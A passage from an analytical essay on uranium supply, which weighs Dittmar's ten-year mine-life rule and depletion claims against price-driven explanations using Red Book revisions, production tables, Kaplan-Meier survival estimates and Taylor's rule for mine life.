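France offers some support for each explanation. Around 1970 it had mined about 10 kt and reported resources of about 70 kt, a total close to the 76 kt it eventually produced. By the end of 1985 it had mined 50 kt and still reported resources of 82 kt below $80 per kilogram. Its output peaked in 1988. Its reported remaining resources then fell from 67 to 28 kt in 1991, and from 13 to 0.19 kt in 2001.

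The United States made a much larger cut in 1983, removing almost 1 Mt from its reasonably assured and inferred resources. Zittel and Schindler took these cuts as evidence that the earlier figures had been unreliable, though they conceded that American output could have fallen for many reasons. Rising mining costs can also push known uranium above a cost limit. In either case, a forecaster relying on the earlier totals would have predicted too much production.

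### Totals that grow despite mining

World totals have mostly moved the other way since 2001. Dittmar compiled the figures below from successive Red Books, for uranium at up to $130 per kilogram.

| Edition | Reasonably assured | Inferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.85 Mt | 1.08 Mt | 3.93 Mt |
| 2003 | 3.17 Mt | 1.42 Mt | 4.59 Mt |
| 2005 | 3.30 Mt | 1.45 Mt | 4.74 Mt |
| 2007 | 3.34 Mt | 2.13 Mt | 5.47 Mt |

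The total grew by 1.5 Mt in six years, while mines extracted about 0.24 Mt. By the start of 2023 the total had reached 5.93 Mt, although mines had extracted roughly another 0.8 Mt. The $130 limit does not rise with inflation, so it became stricter over the period.

Dittmar argued that the increase between 2005 and 2007 was not real because 94% of it was in inferred resources, which he described as "not yet discovered". But inferred resources belong to known deposits. The better-established class also rose by about 40 kt in those two years, while mines extracted about 80 kt, so countries must have added roughly 120 kt to it.

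Dittmar's criticism of the national figures is stronger. Niger's reasonably assured resources below $40 per kilogram went from 90 kt in the 2003 edition to 173 kt in 2005 and 21 kt in 2007. Russia's inferred resources between $40 and $130 rose from 19 to 337 kt between the 2005 and 2007 editions, accounting for almost half of the growth in the world's inferred resources. Dittmar found hardly any explanation for such changes. He suggested that governments might raise their figures to attract investors, or that low figures for Niger might keep competitors away, but he gave no direct evidence for either.

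At least in Niger, most of the change was in the estimated cost. Its reasonably assured resources up to $130 rose from 102 to 180 and then 243 kt. Resources below $40 fell sharply, while those in the more expensive bands rose from 8 to 222 kt. A forecast that counted only the cheapest uranium would therefore have lost most of Niger's supply, while one that used the $130 limit would have gained some.

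When the Nuclear Energy Agency published the 2007 edition, it attributed the growth to "new discoveries and re-evaluations of known resources, encouraged by higher prices". This explanation fits the overall pattern but doesn't justify any particular country's figure.

Dittmar also compared changes in the resource figures with the amounts mined. Australia extracted 34 kt between 2003 and 2006, yet its cheapest reasonably assured resources grew by 20 kt, so it must have added 54 kt. He found this puzzling, but we would expect it if companies were drilling around their mines and moving inferred ore into the reasonably assured class. In Canada, the same category fell by 27 kt while miners extracted 44 kt, and Dittmar accepted that new ore could explain the difference.

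Finally, Dittmar used the cost bands to test the idea that higher prices make far more uranium available. In the 2007 edition, reasonably assured resources were 1.77 Mt below $40, 0.83 Mt between $40 and $80, and 0.74 Mt between $80 and $130. He concluded that the data contradicted the idea, since the expensive bands held less. But the bands include only ore that companies have looked for, and companies look mainly for ore they can mine at a profit.

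These revisions shift the forecast peak by decades. If output starts at 50 kt and grows 2% a year in each case, the half rule gives a peak in 2030 from the 2001 total, 2044 from the 2007 total and 2062 from the total at the start of 2023. The choice of resource class also changes the forecast within a single edition. Dittmar suggested that perhaps only reasonably assured resources below $40 were realistic. Counting only those resources would move the peak for the 2007 edition from 2044 to 2022.

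## The view that price limits output before depletion does

Many resource economists would expect resource totals to grow despite mining, because they think the price largely determines how much ore is worth mining. When a mineral runs short, its price rises. Companies then explore more, mine poorer ore and keep old mines open, while buyers use less or switch to substitutes, until the price falls. The German geologist Friedrich-Wilhelm Wellmer and his colleagues call this the feedback control cycle of mineral supply. If they are right, output often falls because the price is low, and such a fall is poor evidence that the ore is running out.

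### How a higher price adds supply

The quickest response comes from mines that are already open. Suppose that mining and processing a tonne of rock costs c dollars, the metal sells for p dollars a kilogram, and the plant recovers a fraction r of it. The lowest grade worth processing, in kilograms of metal per tonne of rock, is

g = c / (p × r)

If c is $50 and r is 90%, this grade is 0.69 kg a tonne at a price of $80 and half that at $160. When the price doubles, rock between the two grades changes from waste to ore, and the mine lasts longer. But if the owners do not enlarge the plant, the poorer rock takes up some of its capacity, and the mine's yearly output can fall.

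Higher prices also fund exploration. *Endangering the integrity of science by misusing unvalidated models and untested assumptions* attributes the 1970s boom in mineral exploration partly to fears of scarcity after the Club of Rome's report on the limits to growth. The World Nuclear Association put the worldwide cost of finding new uranium resources at about $1.50 a kilogram, when uranium sold for $78. Much of the uranium lies deep, and in Canada's Athabasca Basin, which contains McArthur River and Cigar Lake, early surface exploration could find only a quarter of what had been discovered by the mid-2000s. Finding the rest took deeper surveys and better geological models.

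Buyers can respond too, by having enrichment plants extract more of the fissile uranium-235 from each kilogram of uranium. Mainly for this reason, the Red Book lowered its estimate of annual uranium requirements per gigawatt of reactor capacity from 175 to 160 tU between 2012 and 2016. Uranium was getting cheaper at the time, so the reduction was probably due more to spare enrichment capacity than to scarcity.

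Economists therefore tend to treat a long rise in the inflation-adjusted price as a better warning of scarcity than any resource total. The Association cites the ecologist Paul Ehrlich's 1980 bet with the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade. All five became cheaper. The result is weak evidence for the feedback cycle, because prices also fall when demand is weak, as it was for copper in the 1980s.

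### How copper production responds to demand

An econometric study of the world copper market from 1880 to 2020 separates these causes. It uses yearly growth in world GDP, yearly growth in copper mine production, and the copper price after inflation. A statistical model predicts each of the three from the previous four years of data and a long-run trend, with separate terms for the world wars. Movements that the model cannot predict count as shocks, and the study distinguishes three kinds by their effects in the first year:

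| Shock | World GDP | Copper production | Copper price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher demand for all commodities | Up | Up | Up |
| Higher copper supply | Up | Up | Down |
| Higher demand for copper alone | Down | Up | Up |

When world GDP unexpectedly grew by 3%, the copper price rose by about 10% and production by about 5%. The first-year rise in production is an assumption, as the table shows, but the size of the response and how long it lasted come from the data.

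The response was strongest in the second year. New mines usually take much longer to develop, so companies probably expanded existing mines or ran them harder, although the data cannot confirm this.

The 5% figure does not apply to every 10% price rise. Higher demand for copper alone raised the price by 13%, yet production showed no clear change after the first year. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that companies respond more to a growing world economy than to the price by itself.

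Most of the long-run growth in copper production came from the trend, which slowed from about 9% a year to about 2%. If that slowdown continued in a straight line, growth would reach zero around 2060. The model does not explain the slowdown, which could come from slower growth in demand, poorer ore, or both.

### Canada and Kazakhstan since 2016

Uranium output fell by a quarter between 2016 and 2020 and had mostly recovered by 2024. The table gives output in tonnes, using figures from the World Nuclear Association's *World Uranium Mining Production*.

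| | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 14,039 | 7,001 | 3,885 | 4,693 | 7,351 | 14,309 |
| Kazakhstan | 24,689 | 21,705 | 19,477 | 21,819 | 21,227 | 23,270 |
| Australia | 6,315 | 6,517 | 6,203 | 4,192 | 4,553 | 4,598 |
| Niger | 3,479 | 2,911 | 2,991 | 2,248 | 2,020 | 962 |
| World | 63,207 | 54,154 | 47,731 | 47,805 | 49,614 | 60,213 |

Canada and Kazakhstan account for 99% of the fall in world uranium output from 2016 to 2020. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, uranium prices fell by more than 70%, to about $20 a pound in 2016–17. Output was nevertheless at its highest in 2016, because many producers still had contracts at better prices. According to the World Nuclear Association, as these contracts expired, producers cut output or suspended mines and supplied customers from stockpiles and purchases.

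Cameco suspended McArthur River in 2018, and Canada's uranium output almost halved that year. In 2020 the pandemic interrupted work at Cigar Lake, which by then produced nearly all of the country's uranium. Cameco restarted McArthur River in 2022. In 2024 McArthur River produced 7,808 tonnes and Cigar Lake 6,501, which together were all of Canada's output.

A depleted mine could not have recovered like this. Canada regained 10.4 kt of yearly output in four years without a new mine, which would have taken ten to twenty years to develop. McArthur River's output in 2024 exceeded its original design rate of 7.2 kt. By the Nuclear Energy Agency's figures, the mine had enough recoverable uranium at the start of 2021, while it was idle, for another 16 years at full capacity.

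In 2009 Dittmar wrote that McArthur River "seems to be past peak". Its output had fallen from 7.2 to 6.4 kt in 2008, and he suggested that only 45–50 kt might be left, enough to last until about 2015 at 7 kt a year. In 2011 he expected the mine's new zones to produce well under 4.5 kt a year after 2016. Taken alone, output between 2018 and 2021 would appear to support his forecasts.

Dittmar could reply that the recent output comes partly from new zones, which he would count as separate deposits. The ten-year rule would then hold for the older zones, but his estimate for the new ones would still be too low. Depletion does affect the mine's output, because the company must keep preparing new areas as old ones run out. Delays in this work helped reduce output to about 5.8 kt in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Cameco, Kazatomprom release 2025 production figures*.

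Kazatomprom began cutting output in 2017 under a policy it calls "value over volume", and Kazakh production in 2018 was 12% below its 2016 level. Production fell further in 2020, this time because the pandemic slowed drilling. Kazakh mines use in situ leaching, in which a company drills wells into the ore, pumps in acid to dissolve the uranium, and pumps the solution back up. Each group of wells runs down within a few years, so output depends on steady drilling.

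An announced cut does not always mean lower production. Kazatomprom cut its 2026 plan by 10% from about 31–32 kt, but the new target of 27.5–29 kt was still above the previous year's 25.8 kt. Its output in the first half of 2026 was 9% higher than a year earlier, according to World Nuclear News' *Mid-year updates from major uranium producers* (2026). The target also depends on having enough sulphuric acid, and World Nuclear News' *'New realities' for Kazatomprom as demand accelerates* (2026) reported delays to a new acid plant. An acid shortage would limit output even with high prices and plenty of ore.

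Australia and Niger look more like cases of depletion. In 2021 Canada and Kazakhstan together produced 3.2 kt more than the year before, but the world total barely moved because Australia and Niger produced 2.8 kt less. The Ranger and Cominak mines closed that year after more than four decades, and neither country's output has recovered since, although prices have. Niger's latest figures are harder to interpret because of the coup there in 2023.

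### The fall after the 1980s

World uranium output fell from almost 70 kt a year around 1980 to an average of about 35 kt between 1990 and 2005, when many of the mines Dittmar considered depleted shut down. He noted that reactors needed about 65 kt a year at the time, so buyers must have obtained some 30 kt a year from other sources.

His totals allow a rough estimate of the uranium already above ground in 1990. Mines had produced about 1,750 kt by then, and reactors had used about 2,000 kt by 2010. At 65 kt a year, reactors would have used 1,300 kt after 1990 and therefore 700 kt before. That leaves about 1,050 kt in weapons and stockpiles in 1990, equal to 16 years of reactor demand. The military held much of it, but mines still had to compete with whatever governments and utilities released.

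According to the World Nuclear Association, civilian stocks built up after utilities signed long contracts in the 1970s for uranium to fuel reactors that they later cancelled or never ordered. Western mines produced more than reactors needed until 1985, and utilities then used up their stocks instead of buying new uranium. Uranium from the former Soviet Union reached Western buyers from 1993, and the United States and Russia turned weapons uranium into reactor fuel. Military uranium supplied about 15% of reactor demand until 2013. That is about 10 kt a year, or a third of the gap, so civilian stocks and other sources must have covered most of it.

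Prices also suggest that depletion was not the main cause. If mines could not meet demand because they had run out of ore, buyers should have bid up the price. Instead, falling prices discouraged exploration from the mid-1980s, and prices did not start to rise strongly until 2003, as the industry expected stocks to dwindle. By mid-2007 the spot price had risen 13-fold. World output then grew from 39.6 kt in 2006 to 63.2 kt in 2016.

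Most of that growth came from Kazakhstan, however, and very little from the countries whose mines had closed. The price rise brought new deposits into production but did not revive the old industries of Europe or the United States. American mines produced only 6 tonnes in 2020 and 534 tonnes in 2025, the latter their highest output in nine years, according to World Nuclear News' *US uranium production up again* (2026). The country still has uranium worth mining, but its 2025 output was only about 3% of its 1981 output.

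Dittmar's explanation may therefore hold for many individual mines without explaining the world total. Low-cost mines in the Athabasca Basin also took sales from more expensive ones elsewhere. An American mine could close because its best ore was gone, because Canadian ore was cheaper, or for both reasons.

### Slow mines and missing expensive ore

A high price cannot produce a new mine quickly. The Association says it takes 10–15 years or more to get from exploration to income from production. Husab in Namibia opened in 2016, nine years after the price peak and close to the bottom of the market. World Nuclear News' *Faster permitting urged for uranium mines* (2026) reported that speakers at a London conference in December 2026 wanted governments to speed up permits. Because new mines take so long, output could fall for a decade even if the world had plenty of uranium that was profitable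 to mine.

Idle mines can raise output sooner, but they also need money and skilled workers, as the Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) warned. Once they have restarted, further growth has to come from expansions and new mines, and the restarted mines eventually run out. The Association accepts that depletion raises costs, but argues that new discoveries and better technology can lower them faster. This has often happened, but it is not guaranteed to continue.

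Dittmar's most direct challenge concerns poorer ore. He quoted an estimate by the geologists Kenneth Deffeyes and Ian MacGregor that extractable uranium increases perhaps 300-fold with each tenfold drop in ore grade. By that estimate, if the cost per kilogram is inversely proportional to the grade, there should be about 18 or 19 times as much uranium at up to $130 a kilogram as at up to $40. In the 2007 Red Book, reasonably assured resources at up to $130 were less than twice those at up to $40, which Dittmar took as evidence against the price argument.

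But companies had had little reason to look for expensive ore. Uranium sold for about $78 a kilogram in September 2005, after years at much lower prices, so a mine with costs of $80–130 a kilogram would have lost money until shortly before the 2007 edition. That left companies hardly any time to explore for such ore and report it.

Countries also differed widely in the share of their reasonably assured resources that they reported in the cheapest class: 98% in Australia, 82% in Canada, 62% in Kazakhstan, 28% in Russia and 9% in Niger. Dittmar thought the contradiction was clearest if Australia and Canada had the most reliable data. But a country with plenty of cheap uranium has the least reason to drill for more costly deposits, so even accurate figures from these two countries would be a poor guide to how much expensive uranium exists.

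The pattern has since reversed. Rosatom's *Uranium*, a newsletter article from the Russian state nuclear company, puts resources below $80 at about a quarter of the total in the 2024 Red Book. If this refers to recoverable uranium, the classes compare as follows, with inferred resources included:

| Cost per kilogram | 2007 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $80 | 4.46 Mt | About 2.0 Mt |
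| $80–130 | 1.01 Mt | About 3.9 Mt |
| $130–260 | No figure | 2.0 Mt |

This does not support the 300-fold estimate, because the total at up to $130 grew by only 8%. Inflation probably moved much of the uranium into a more expensive class without any new discovery. Because these figures can change this much, they are a poor test of either view.

The pace at which countries add resources fits the price argument better. Between the 2001 and 2007 editions of the Red Book, they added about 1.8 Mt at up to $130, including enough to replace the uranium mined, and prices rose steeply in the second half of that period. From the start of 2017 to the start of 2023, after the price slump, the total fell from 6.14 to 5.93 Mt while mines extracted 0.31 Mt, so countries added only about 0.1 Mt. Inflation may explain part of the difference. World Nuclear News, citing the 2026 Red Book, reported that spending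 on exploration and mine development then recovered to $1.8 billion in 2023–24 and that resources at up to $260 grew by 2.1% despite mining.

### Telling depletion from low prices

A forecaster who sees output fall can look for other evidence of the cause:

| Evidence | If prices are too low | If the ore is running out |
|---|---|---|
| Price while output falls | Low or falling | Rising, unless stocks or other mines fill the gap |
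| Plant | Idle but maintained | Closed for good |
| Ore grade | Steady, or higher if the owner mines the best ore first | Usually falling |
| Uranium left at the mine | Enough for many years | Little |
| Output after prices recover | Rises within a few years | Stays low |

In 2021, idle capacity would have been the most useful clue to whether price or depletion was limiting output. Twelve of the idled mines on the Nuclear Energy Agency's list had a combined capacity of 28.7 kt a year. Annual world output had fallen by 15.5 kt since 2016, so these mines could in principle have replaced the whole loss.

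Remaining reserves are less reliable, because after a long price slump a mine may appear exhausted when much of its ore remains but is unprofitable to mine. It is safer to also check the resources and the price the owner assumed.

Average ore grades can also mislead when countries' shares of production change. *The role of transdisciplinarity for mineral economics and mineral resource management* gives an example from phosphate mining, where China's rapid growth in output raised the world average even though grades fell slightly in other countries. Similarly, the average could fall if a country with low-grade ore expanded its output. Grades from the same mine over several years are better evidence, provided the owner has not switched to richer or poorer parts of the deposit.

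Some falls in output have causes other than price or depletion. In May 2026 floods destroyed a bridge on the supply route to McArthur River and Key Lake, which stopped production at the mill and slowed mining for about two weeks.

A restart is strong evidence that a mine still had ore, but staying closed is only weak evidence that the ore ran out. Cameco expected to spend 62–67 million Canadian dollars in 2026 maintaining its idle higher-cost mines, including Rabbit Lake. At the start of 2021, Rabbit Lake had only about four years of production left at full capacity. A higher price might justify reopening it, but so might finding more ore nearby, which would spread the restart cost over more years.

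## How long mines have lasted

Rabbit Lake produced uranium for 41 years, but four of its five deposits lasted nine years or less. Dittmar gave the dates and tonnages up to 2010, and production continued until Cameco suspended the mine in 2016.

| Deposit | Years of mining | Uranium mined |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit Lake, main | 1975–84 | 15.8 kt |
| Collins Bay B | 1985–91 | 11.3 kt |
| Collins Bay D and A | 1995–96 and 1995–97 | 8.6 kt together |
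| Eagle Point | 1994–98 and 2003–16 | 24.9 kt by 2010, about 33 kt by 2016 |

The last figure is partly an estimate. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium in Canada* gives 5.2 kt for 2013–16, and output in 2011 and 2012 was probably about 1.4 kt a year. Dittmar quoted an official estimate of 8.172 kt left at Eagle Point in 2010 and called its precision suspect. The mine went on to produce about 8.1 kt without exhausting the ore. Cameco still reports about 15 kt of indicated and 13 kt of inferred resources there.

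Both sides in the dispute over mine life can therefore cite Rabbit Lake, because its deposits had short lives and the centre had a long one. But the mill produced about 4.5 kt a year in 1997–98 and less than 1.5 kt a year in 2008–10, so neither lifetime describes its output well.

### Mills that outlast their mines

The gap is wider at Key Lake, also in Saskatchewan. Its mill opened in 1983 to treat ore from two nearby deposits. One supplied it for about four years and the other for about twelve. The Key Lake mine has produced nothing since 2002, but the mill now treats ore from McArthur River, 80 kilometres away. Cameco plans to continue until 2044, when the mill would be 61 years old.

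The McClean Lake mill treated ore from its own pits from 1999 to 2010 and has treated Cigar Lake ore since 2014. In June 2025 the French company Orano, which operates McClean Lake, resumed mining at the site, in the McClean Lake North deposit. It cuts the ore with a water jet lowered down a borehole from the surface. A closure date of 2010 for McClean Lake would therefore apply only to the pits.

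Twenty years is therefore a modest life for a Saskatchewan centre. It is harder to determine whether ten years is right for a single deposit.

### The deposits that had not finished

Dittmar's ten-year rule fitted his Canadian and Australian deposits closely, but he listed five of the ten as still producing in 2010: Eagle Point, McClean Lake, Zone 2 at McArthur River, Ranger No. 3 and Beverley. These five had supplied 179 kt of the ten deposits' 310 kt. The rule predicted 180 kt from them over their whole lives, so further output would soon make the fit worse.

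For a deposit that is still producing, we know only that its final life will be longer than its life so far. Statisticians call this right-censoring. Leaving such deposits out of the sample tends to make the average life too short, because long-lived deposits are the most likely to be still producing. Treating their present age as their final age also makes the average too short.

The standard remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Each time a deposit closes, the analyst works out what share of the deposits still in the count survived that point, then multiplies these shares together:

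S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated share of deposits that last longer than t, dᵢ is the number that close at age i, and nᵢ is the number still in the count just before that age. The product covers every closing age up to t. An unfinished deposit stays in the count until the age at which it was last observed, then drops out without counting as a closure.

The example below applies this to Dittmar's ten rows. It measures mine life in years at full output, which his rule sets at ten years.

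| Years at full output | What happens | Deposits in the count | Share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | Collins Bay B ends | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 7.2 | Beverley drops out, unfinished | 9 | 90% |
| 7.8 | Key Lake (2) ends | 8 | 90% × 7/8 = 79% |
| 8.2 | McClean Lake drops out | 7 | 79% |
| 9.1 | Eagle Point drops out | 6 | 79% |
| 10.2 | Cluff Lake ends, then Zone 2 drops out | 5 | 79% × 4/5 = 63% |
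| 11.3 | Rabbit Lake main ends | 3 | 63% × 2/3 = 42% |
| 11.5 | Ranger No. 3 drops out | 2 | 42% |
| 13.2 | Ranger No. 1 ends | 1 | 0% |

The median life, the age at which the share falls below half, is 11.3 years. The average, which equals the area under the curve, is 11.0 years. If all ten deposits had finished in 2010, the median would be 9.7 years and the average 9.5. Correcting for censoring therefore adds about a year and a half to each.

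The method assumes that unfinished deposits had the same prospects as others of their age. That is doubtful for Beverley, whose output in 2010 was already less than half that of its best year. The end of the curve is also unreliable. It reaches zero at 13.2 years only because Ranger No. 1 was the last deposit in the count, so these data cannot show whether a few deposits last 20 or 30 years.

### The same sample, fifteen years later

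Later production figures fill in most of the missing totals. Geoscience Australia, the country's geological survey, puts Ranger's lifetime production at about 112 kt. Subtracting Dittmar's 36.9 kt for the first ore body leaves 75 kt for Ranger No. 3, compared with the 48 ± 10 kt that his rule predicted. The 75 kt equals almost 16 years of full output. Eagle Point's 33 kt equals about 12 years. McClean Lake's pits added no significant production after 2010.

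Zone 2 at McArthur River has produced uranium since 1999, except while the mine was suspended, and is nearly mined out. Cameco says 3.5 million pounds of reserves remain there, or about 1.3 kt. The company's production total covers all the zones, but if Zone 2 followed the 2009 plan until 2016, it has yielded at least 100 kt, equal to 14 years at full output.

With these figures, and nothing added for Beverley, the ten rows total about 365 kt, compared with the 319 ± 24 kt that Dittmar's rule predicted. Without the planned output from Zone 2 after 2010, the total would be 338 kt, within his margin.

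A new Kaplan-Meier estimate using the later totals gives an average of 11.2 years, almost the same as the corrected estimate from the 2010 data. So the ten-year figure was slightly too short for a typical deposit in the sample, but much closer than twenty years would have been.

Some of the older tonnages may also be too low. Cameco gives 209.8 million pounds for Key Lake, or about 81 kt, while Dittmar's two Key Lake rows add up to 74 kt. For Rabbit Lake, Cameco gives 203 million pounds, or 78 kt, while Dittmar's figures plus the estimated output after 2010 come to about 69 kt. If Cameco's totals are right and the missing uranium came from the deposits in the table, those deposits lasted about a tenth longer at full output than calculated.

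A mine's life in years at full output can differ from its life in calendar years. Ranger No. 3 took 24 years to produce the equivalent of 16 years at full output, and ran at a low rate for much of that time.

### What happened to the mines Dittmar named

Dittmar also predicted when particular mines and centres would close or decline. These predictions are a better test than the table of deposits because he made them in advance.

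| Mine or centre | Expected in 2011 | Outcome or present plan | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| McArthur River | Owner's plan ended in 2030–33; Dittmar expected lower output than planned | Planned until 2044 | Suspension, slower mining and some added ore |
| Cigar Lake | End of plateau around 2027 | Planned until 2036 | Plan now includes the western part of the ore body |
| Ranger | End around 2015 | Mining ended in 2012, production in January 2021 | Stockpiled ore, then expiry of the mining authority |
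| Olympic Dam | Existing operation ends around 2015 | 2.7 kt in 2024 | Very large ore body that also yields copper |
| Rössing | 2010 output lasts until 2020 | 2.2 kt in 2024 | Several deposits and later closing plans |
| Langer Heinrich | End around 2020 | Idle from 2018, producing again in 2024 | Low prices |
| Arlit and Akouta | Full output until about 2016, then decline | Akouta closed in 2021; Niger produced 1.0 kt in 2024 | Ageing mines, and disruption after the 2023 coup |

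Cigar Lake is the clearest test of the rule, because Dittmar applied it before the mine began production in 2014. According to World Nuclear News' *Cameco, Orano take full ownership of Cigar Lake*, the mine had produced about 174.5 million pounds (67 kt) by the end of 2025 and had another 66 kt in reserves. If the owners mine all of that, Cigar Lake will yield about 133 kt, compared with the 70 ± 14 kt that the rule predicted.

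The new total is almost exactly the sum of the 80 kt of reserves and 52 kt of inferred resources that Dittmar listed in 2011. Further drilling and planning have apparently turned most of those inferred resources, or an equal amount of other ore, into reserves.

Cameco describes the eastern and western parts of Cigar Lake as sections of one lens of ore about 1,950 metres long. Dittmar might argue that the western part is a second deposit, as he did for Panel 5 at McArthur River, but in 2011 he applied the rule to Cigar Lake as a whole. If he had counted two deposits, he would have had to forecast a second period of production.

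The rule has not yet failed if judged by output alone. By the end of 2025 the mine had produced the equivalent of 9.7 years at its full rate of 6.9 kt a year. It produced 7.3 kt in 2025, slightly above that rate, and World Nuclear News reported that Cameco had kept its production target for 2026. At the full rate, total output would pass 84 kt, the top of Dittmar's range, around mid-2028. Under the extension Cameco announced in 2024, the mine would have ten years at full output and then a two-year run-down. That plan still depends on regulatory approval, and the current operating licence runs only to June 2031.

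McArthur River's closing date has also moved later, but mostly for reasons other than new ore. Cameco's *McArthur River Mine/Key Lake Mill*, which covers 2015, gave a closing date of 2033, and the date is now 2044. A halt in production accounts for nearly five of the eleven extra years. The planned rate has also fallen, from a target of about 8.4 kt a year before the suspension to 6.9 kt, which spreads the remaining uranium over roughly three more years. Drilling in a part of the mine called Zone B added about two years of reserves, which Cameco included in its 2019 technical report. On this rough count, new ore explains only about a fifth of the delay.

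Dittmar doubted the old plan because it depended on much richer ore. Grades have fallen instead. The remaining reserves average 6.48% uranium oxide, and the company now plans to mine 200–400 tonnes of ore a day, compared with 150–200 tonnes in 2015. It relies more on blasthole stoping, in which miners drill and blast ore in larger blocks, because this reduces tunnelling and costs. Dittmar was right that the high-grade plan was unlikely, but the company could make up for poorer ore by mining more of it.

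McArthur River also shows that a mine with several zones can sustain its output for a long time. It reached full output in 2000 and still produced 6.2 kt in 2017, the year before the suspension. The Association's assumption of twenty years or more is reasonable for a mine like this, even though Zone 2 alone would have sustained full output for only about 14 years.

Ranger's closing date depends on what counts as the end of a mine. World Nuclear News' *End of an era for ERA mine* reports that workers took the last ore from Pit 3 in November 2012. That was about three years before Dittmar expected production to cease, and the open-pit ore had lasted about three decades. The mill then ran on stockpiled ore for another eight years, according to World Nuclear News' *Ranger mine ends processing operations*. The legal authority to mine expired in January 2021, and the traditional owners of the land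 declined to extend it, according to World Nuclear Association's *Australia's Uranium Mines*. The company had worked on plans for an underground mine but never put one into production, and the deeper ore stayed in the ground for political and legal reasons.

The ten-year rule is least useful at Olympic Dam. Uranium output there rose above 3 kt a year after 2000 and was still 2.7 kt in 2024. Dittmar thought the low-grade ore would require an open pit up to 1,000 metres deep, but the mine remains underground. The same rock also yields copper, so the owner can keep mining when uranium alone would not be profitable.

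Dittmar also regarded Rössing as a special case. He cited an International Atomic Energy Agency report describing small clusters of rich ore, with about 1% uranium, inside the large low-grade deposit. He thought the company was probably mining mainly these clusters and reporting the average grade. If so, they have lasted longer than he expected, since Rössing still produced 2.2 kt in 2024, 48 years after it opened.

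The owner idled Langer Heinrich in 2018, two years before the ten-year rule would have closed it, but because of low prices rather than the cause the rule assumes. Namibia produced 7.3 kt in 2024. Husab and Rössing supplied 6.6 kt of that, and the remaining 0.7 kt presumably came from Langer Heinrich.

Dittmar's forecast for Niger was much better. According to World Nuclear Association figures, output was still 4.1 kt in 2015, about the full rate he expected, but fell to 3.0 kt by 2020, before Akouta closed and well before the coup. But Dittmar matches Niger to the ten-year rule by counting from about 2006, after the owners had increased production, although Arlit and Akouta had both operated since around 1978.

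Most of Dittmar's errors were underestimates of how long a mine would last. This pattern may not hold for every mine, because his list consists mainly of large mines that were already open or close to opening in 2011. Their owners had more ore to develop and more equipment to protect than the owners of a typical small deposit.

### Larger ore bodies last longer

Deposit size explains some of these differences. Taylor's rule, which a mining engineer of that name proposed in 1977, estimates a mine's life in years from its ore tonnage T:

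life ≈ 0.2 × T^0.25

The rule for estimating a mine's life comes from a relation between ore body size and capacity, which the USGS gives as C = T^0.75/70, where T is the ore tonnage and C is the daily capacity, both in short tons. A mine that works 350 days a year then lasts T/(350C) years, which simplifies to 0.2 × T^0.25. For an ore body of 100 million tonnes (Mt), this gives 0.2 × 100, or 20 years. Using metric tonnes rather than short tons changes the answer by only about 3%.

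| Ore | Yearly capacity | Life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mt | 0.16 Mt | 6 years |
| 10 Mt | 0.9 Mt | 11 years |
| 100 Mt | 5 Mt | 20 years |
| 1,000 Mt | 28 Mt | 36 years |

By this rule, Dittmar's ten years corresponds to an ore body of about 6 Mt and the Association's twenty years to one of 100 Mt, so neither figure applies to mines of every size.

Taylor's rule has broadly held up. *A Test and Comment on Taylor's Rule of Mine Life* (Schaap, 1984) tested it on open-pit mines in porphyry copper deposits, which are large bodies of low-grade ore. On average, mine life rose with the fourth root of reserves. Much of the variation around this average was between regions. Schaap attributed these regional differences to ore grade, the need for roads and other infrastructure, and special taxes.

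Long (2009), in *A test and re-estimation of Taylor's empirical capacity-reserve relationship*, used 1,195 data points and found that capacity grows even more slowly with reserves than Taylor thought. Capacity rose with reserves to the power of 0.65 for open pits and block-cave mines, in which miners undercut a large ore body so that it collapses under its own weight. The exponent was 0.56 for other underground mines. Mine life equals reserves divided by capacity, so the exponent for life is one minus the exponent for capacity.

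| Estimate | Exponent for capacity | Exponent for life | Life if the ore is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.8 times as long |
| Long, open-pit and block-cave | 0.65 | 0.35 | 2.2 times as long |
| Long, other underground | 0.56 | 0.44 | 2.8 times as long |

Long's estimates are strong evidence against using one mine life for deposits of all sizes. Mine life would be the same for all sizes only if capacity rose in proportion to deposit size, which means an exponent of 1, and Long's estimates are well below that. Long found similar results across deposit types, sizes and periods, and suggested that physical limits on mine capacity cause the pattern. For example, a company that wants to double its output to finish sooner may not have room underground for twice as many machines.

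Larger deposits also tended to last longer in Dittmar's own sample. With the later totals, life at full output rises with roughly the 0.3 power of the uranium mined, and the two deposits with the highest totals, Zone 2 and Ranger No. 3, lasted longest. This is only suggestive, because the sample has ten deposits and an error in a deposit's total would change both its size and its calculated life.

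Taylor's rule is much less accurate for individual mines. By the rule, Sierra Gorda's reserves of 1,100 Mt would last about 36 years, but its owners plan to mine them in 19 years. The USGS also noted that observed capacities seem larger than the rule gives, which would make mines' actual lives shorter.

The rich Saskatchewan uranium mines, by contrast, are planned to last longer than Taylor's formula predicts. Cigar Lake's remaining reserves are less than 0.5 Mt of ore, because about a sixth of the ore is uranium oxide. The formula gives the mine five more years, while Cameco plans eleven. McArthur River's 2.6 Mt would last eight years by the formula and 19 by the company's plan. Ore tonnage matters less at these mines than how long it takes to freeze the wet ground, which is two to four years at Cigar Lake, and how much uranium the mills can treat. Forecasters should therefore use the formula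 for groups of ordinary mines, and a mine plan where one exists.

### What the same relation implies for copper

In *Estimating an upper limit for primary copper supply*, Northey, Walsh and colleagues (2026) applied relations like Taylor's to known copper deposits around the world. They used data from working mines to estimate how output depends on reserves and on resources, with separate factors for different deposit types and mining methods. They then calculated how much the remaining deposits could produce if companies mined every known deposit at once. To get a range for the total, they repeated the calculation with randomly drawn values for the uncertain factors.

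| Deposits in 2015 | Number | Copper | Highest yearly output, 90% range | Copper divided by output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reserves | 407 | 640.9 Mt | 22–27 Mt | 24–29 years |
| With resource estimates | 2,296 | 3,054 Mt | 59–69 Mt | 44–52 years |

The last column gives an average life weighted by output, so large mines count for more than small ones. It is not in the study's abstract, but it follows from the other figures. The range reflects uncertainty about the average, and individual mines would vary far more.

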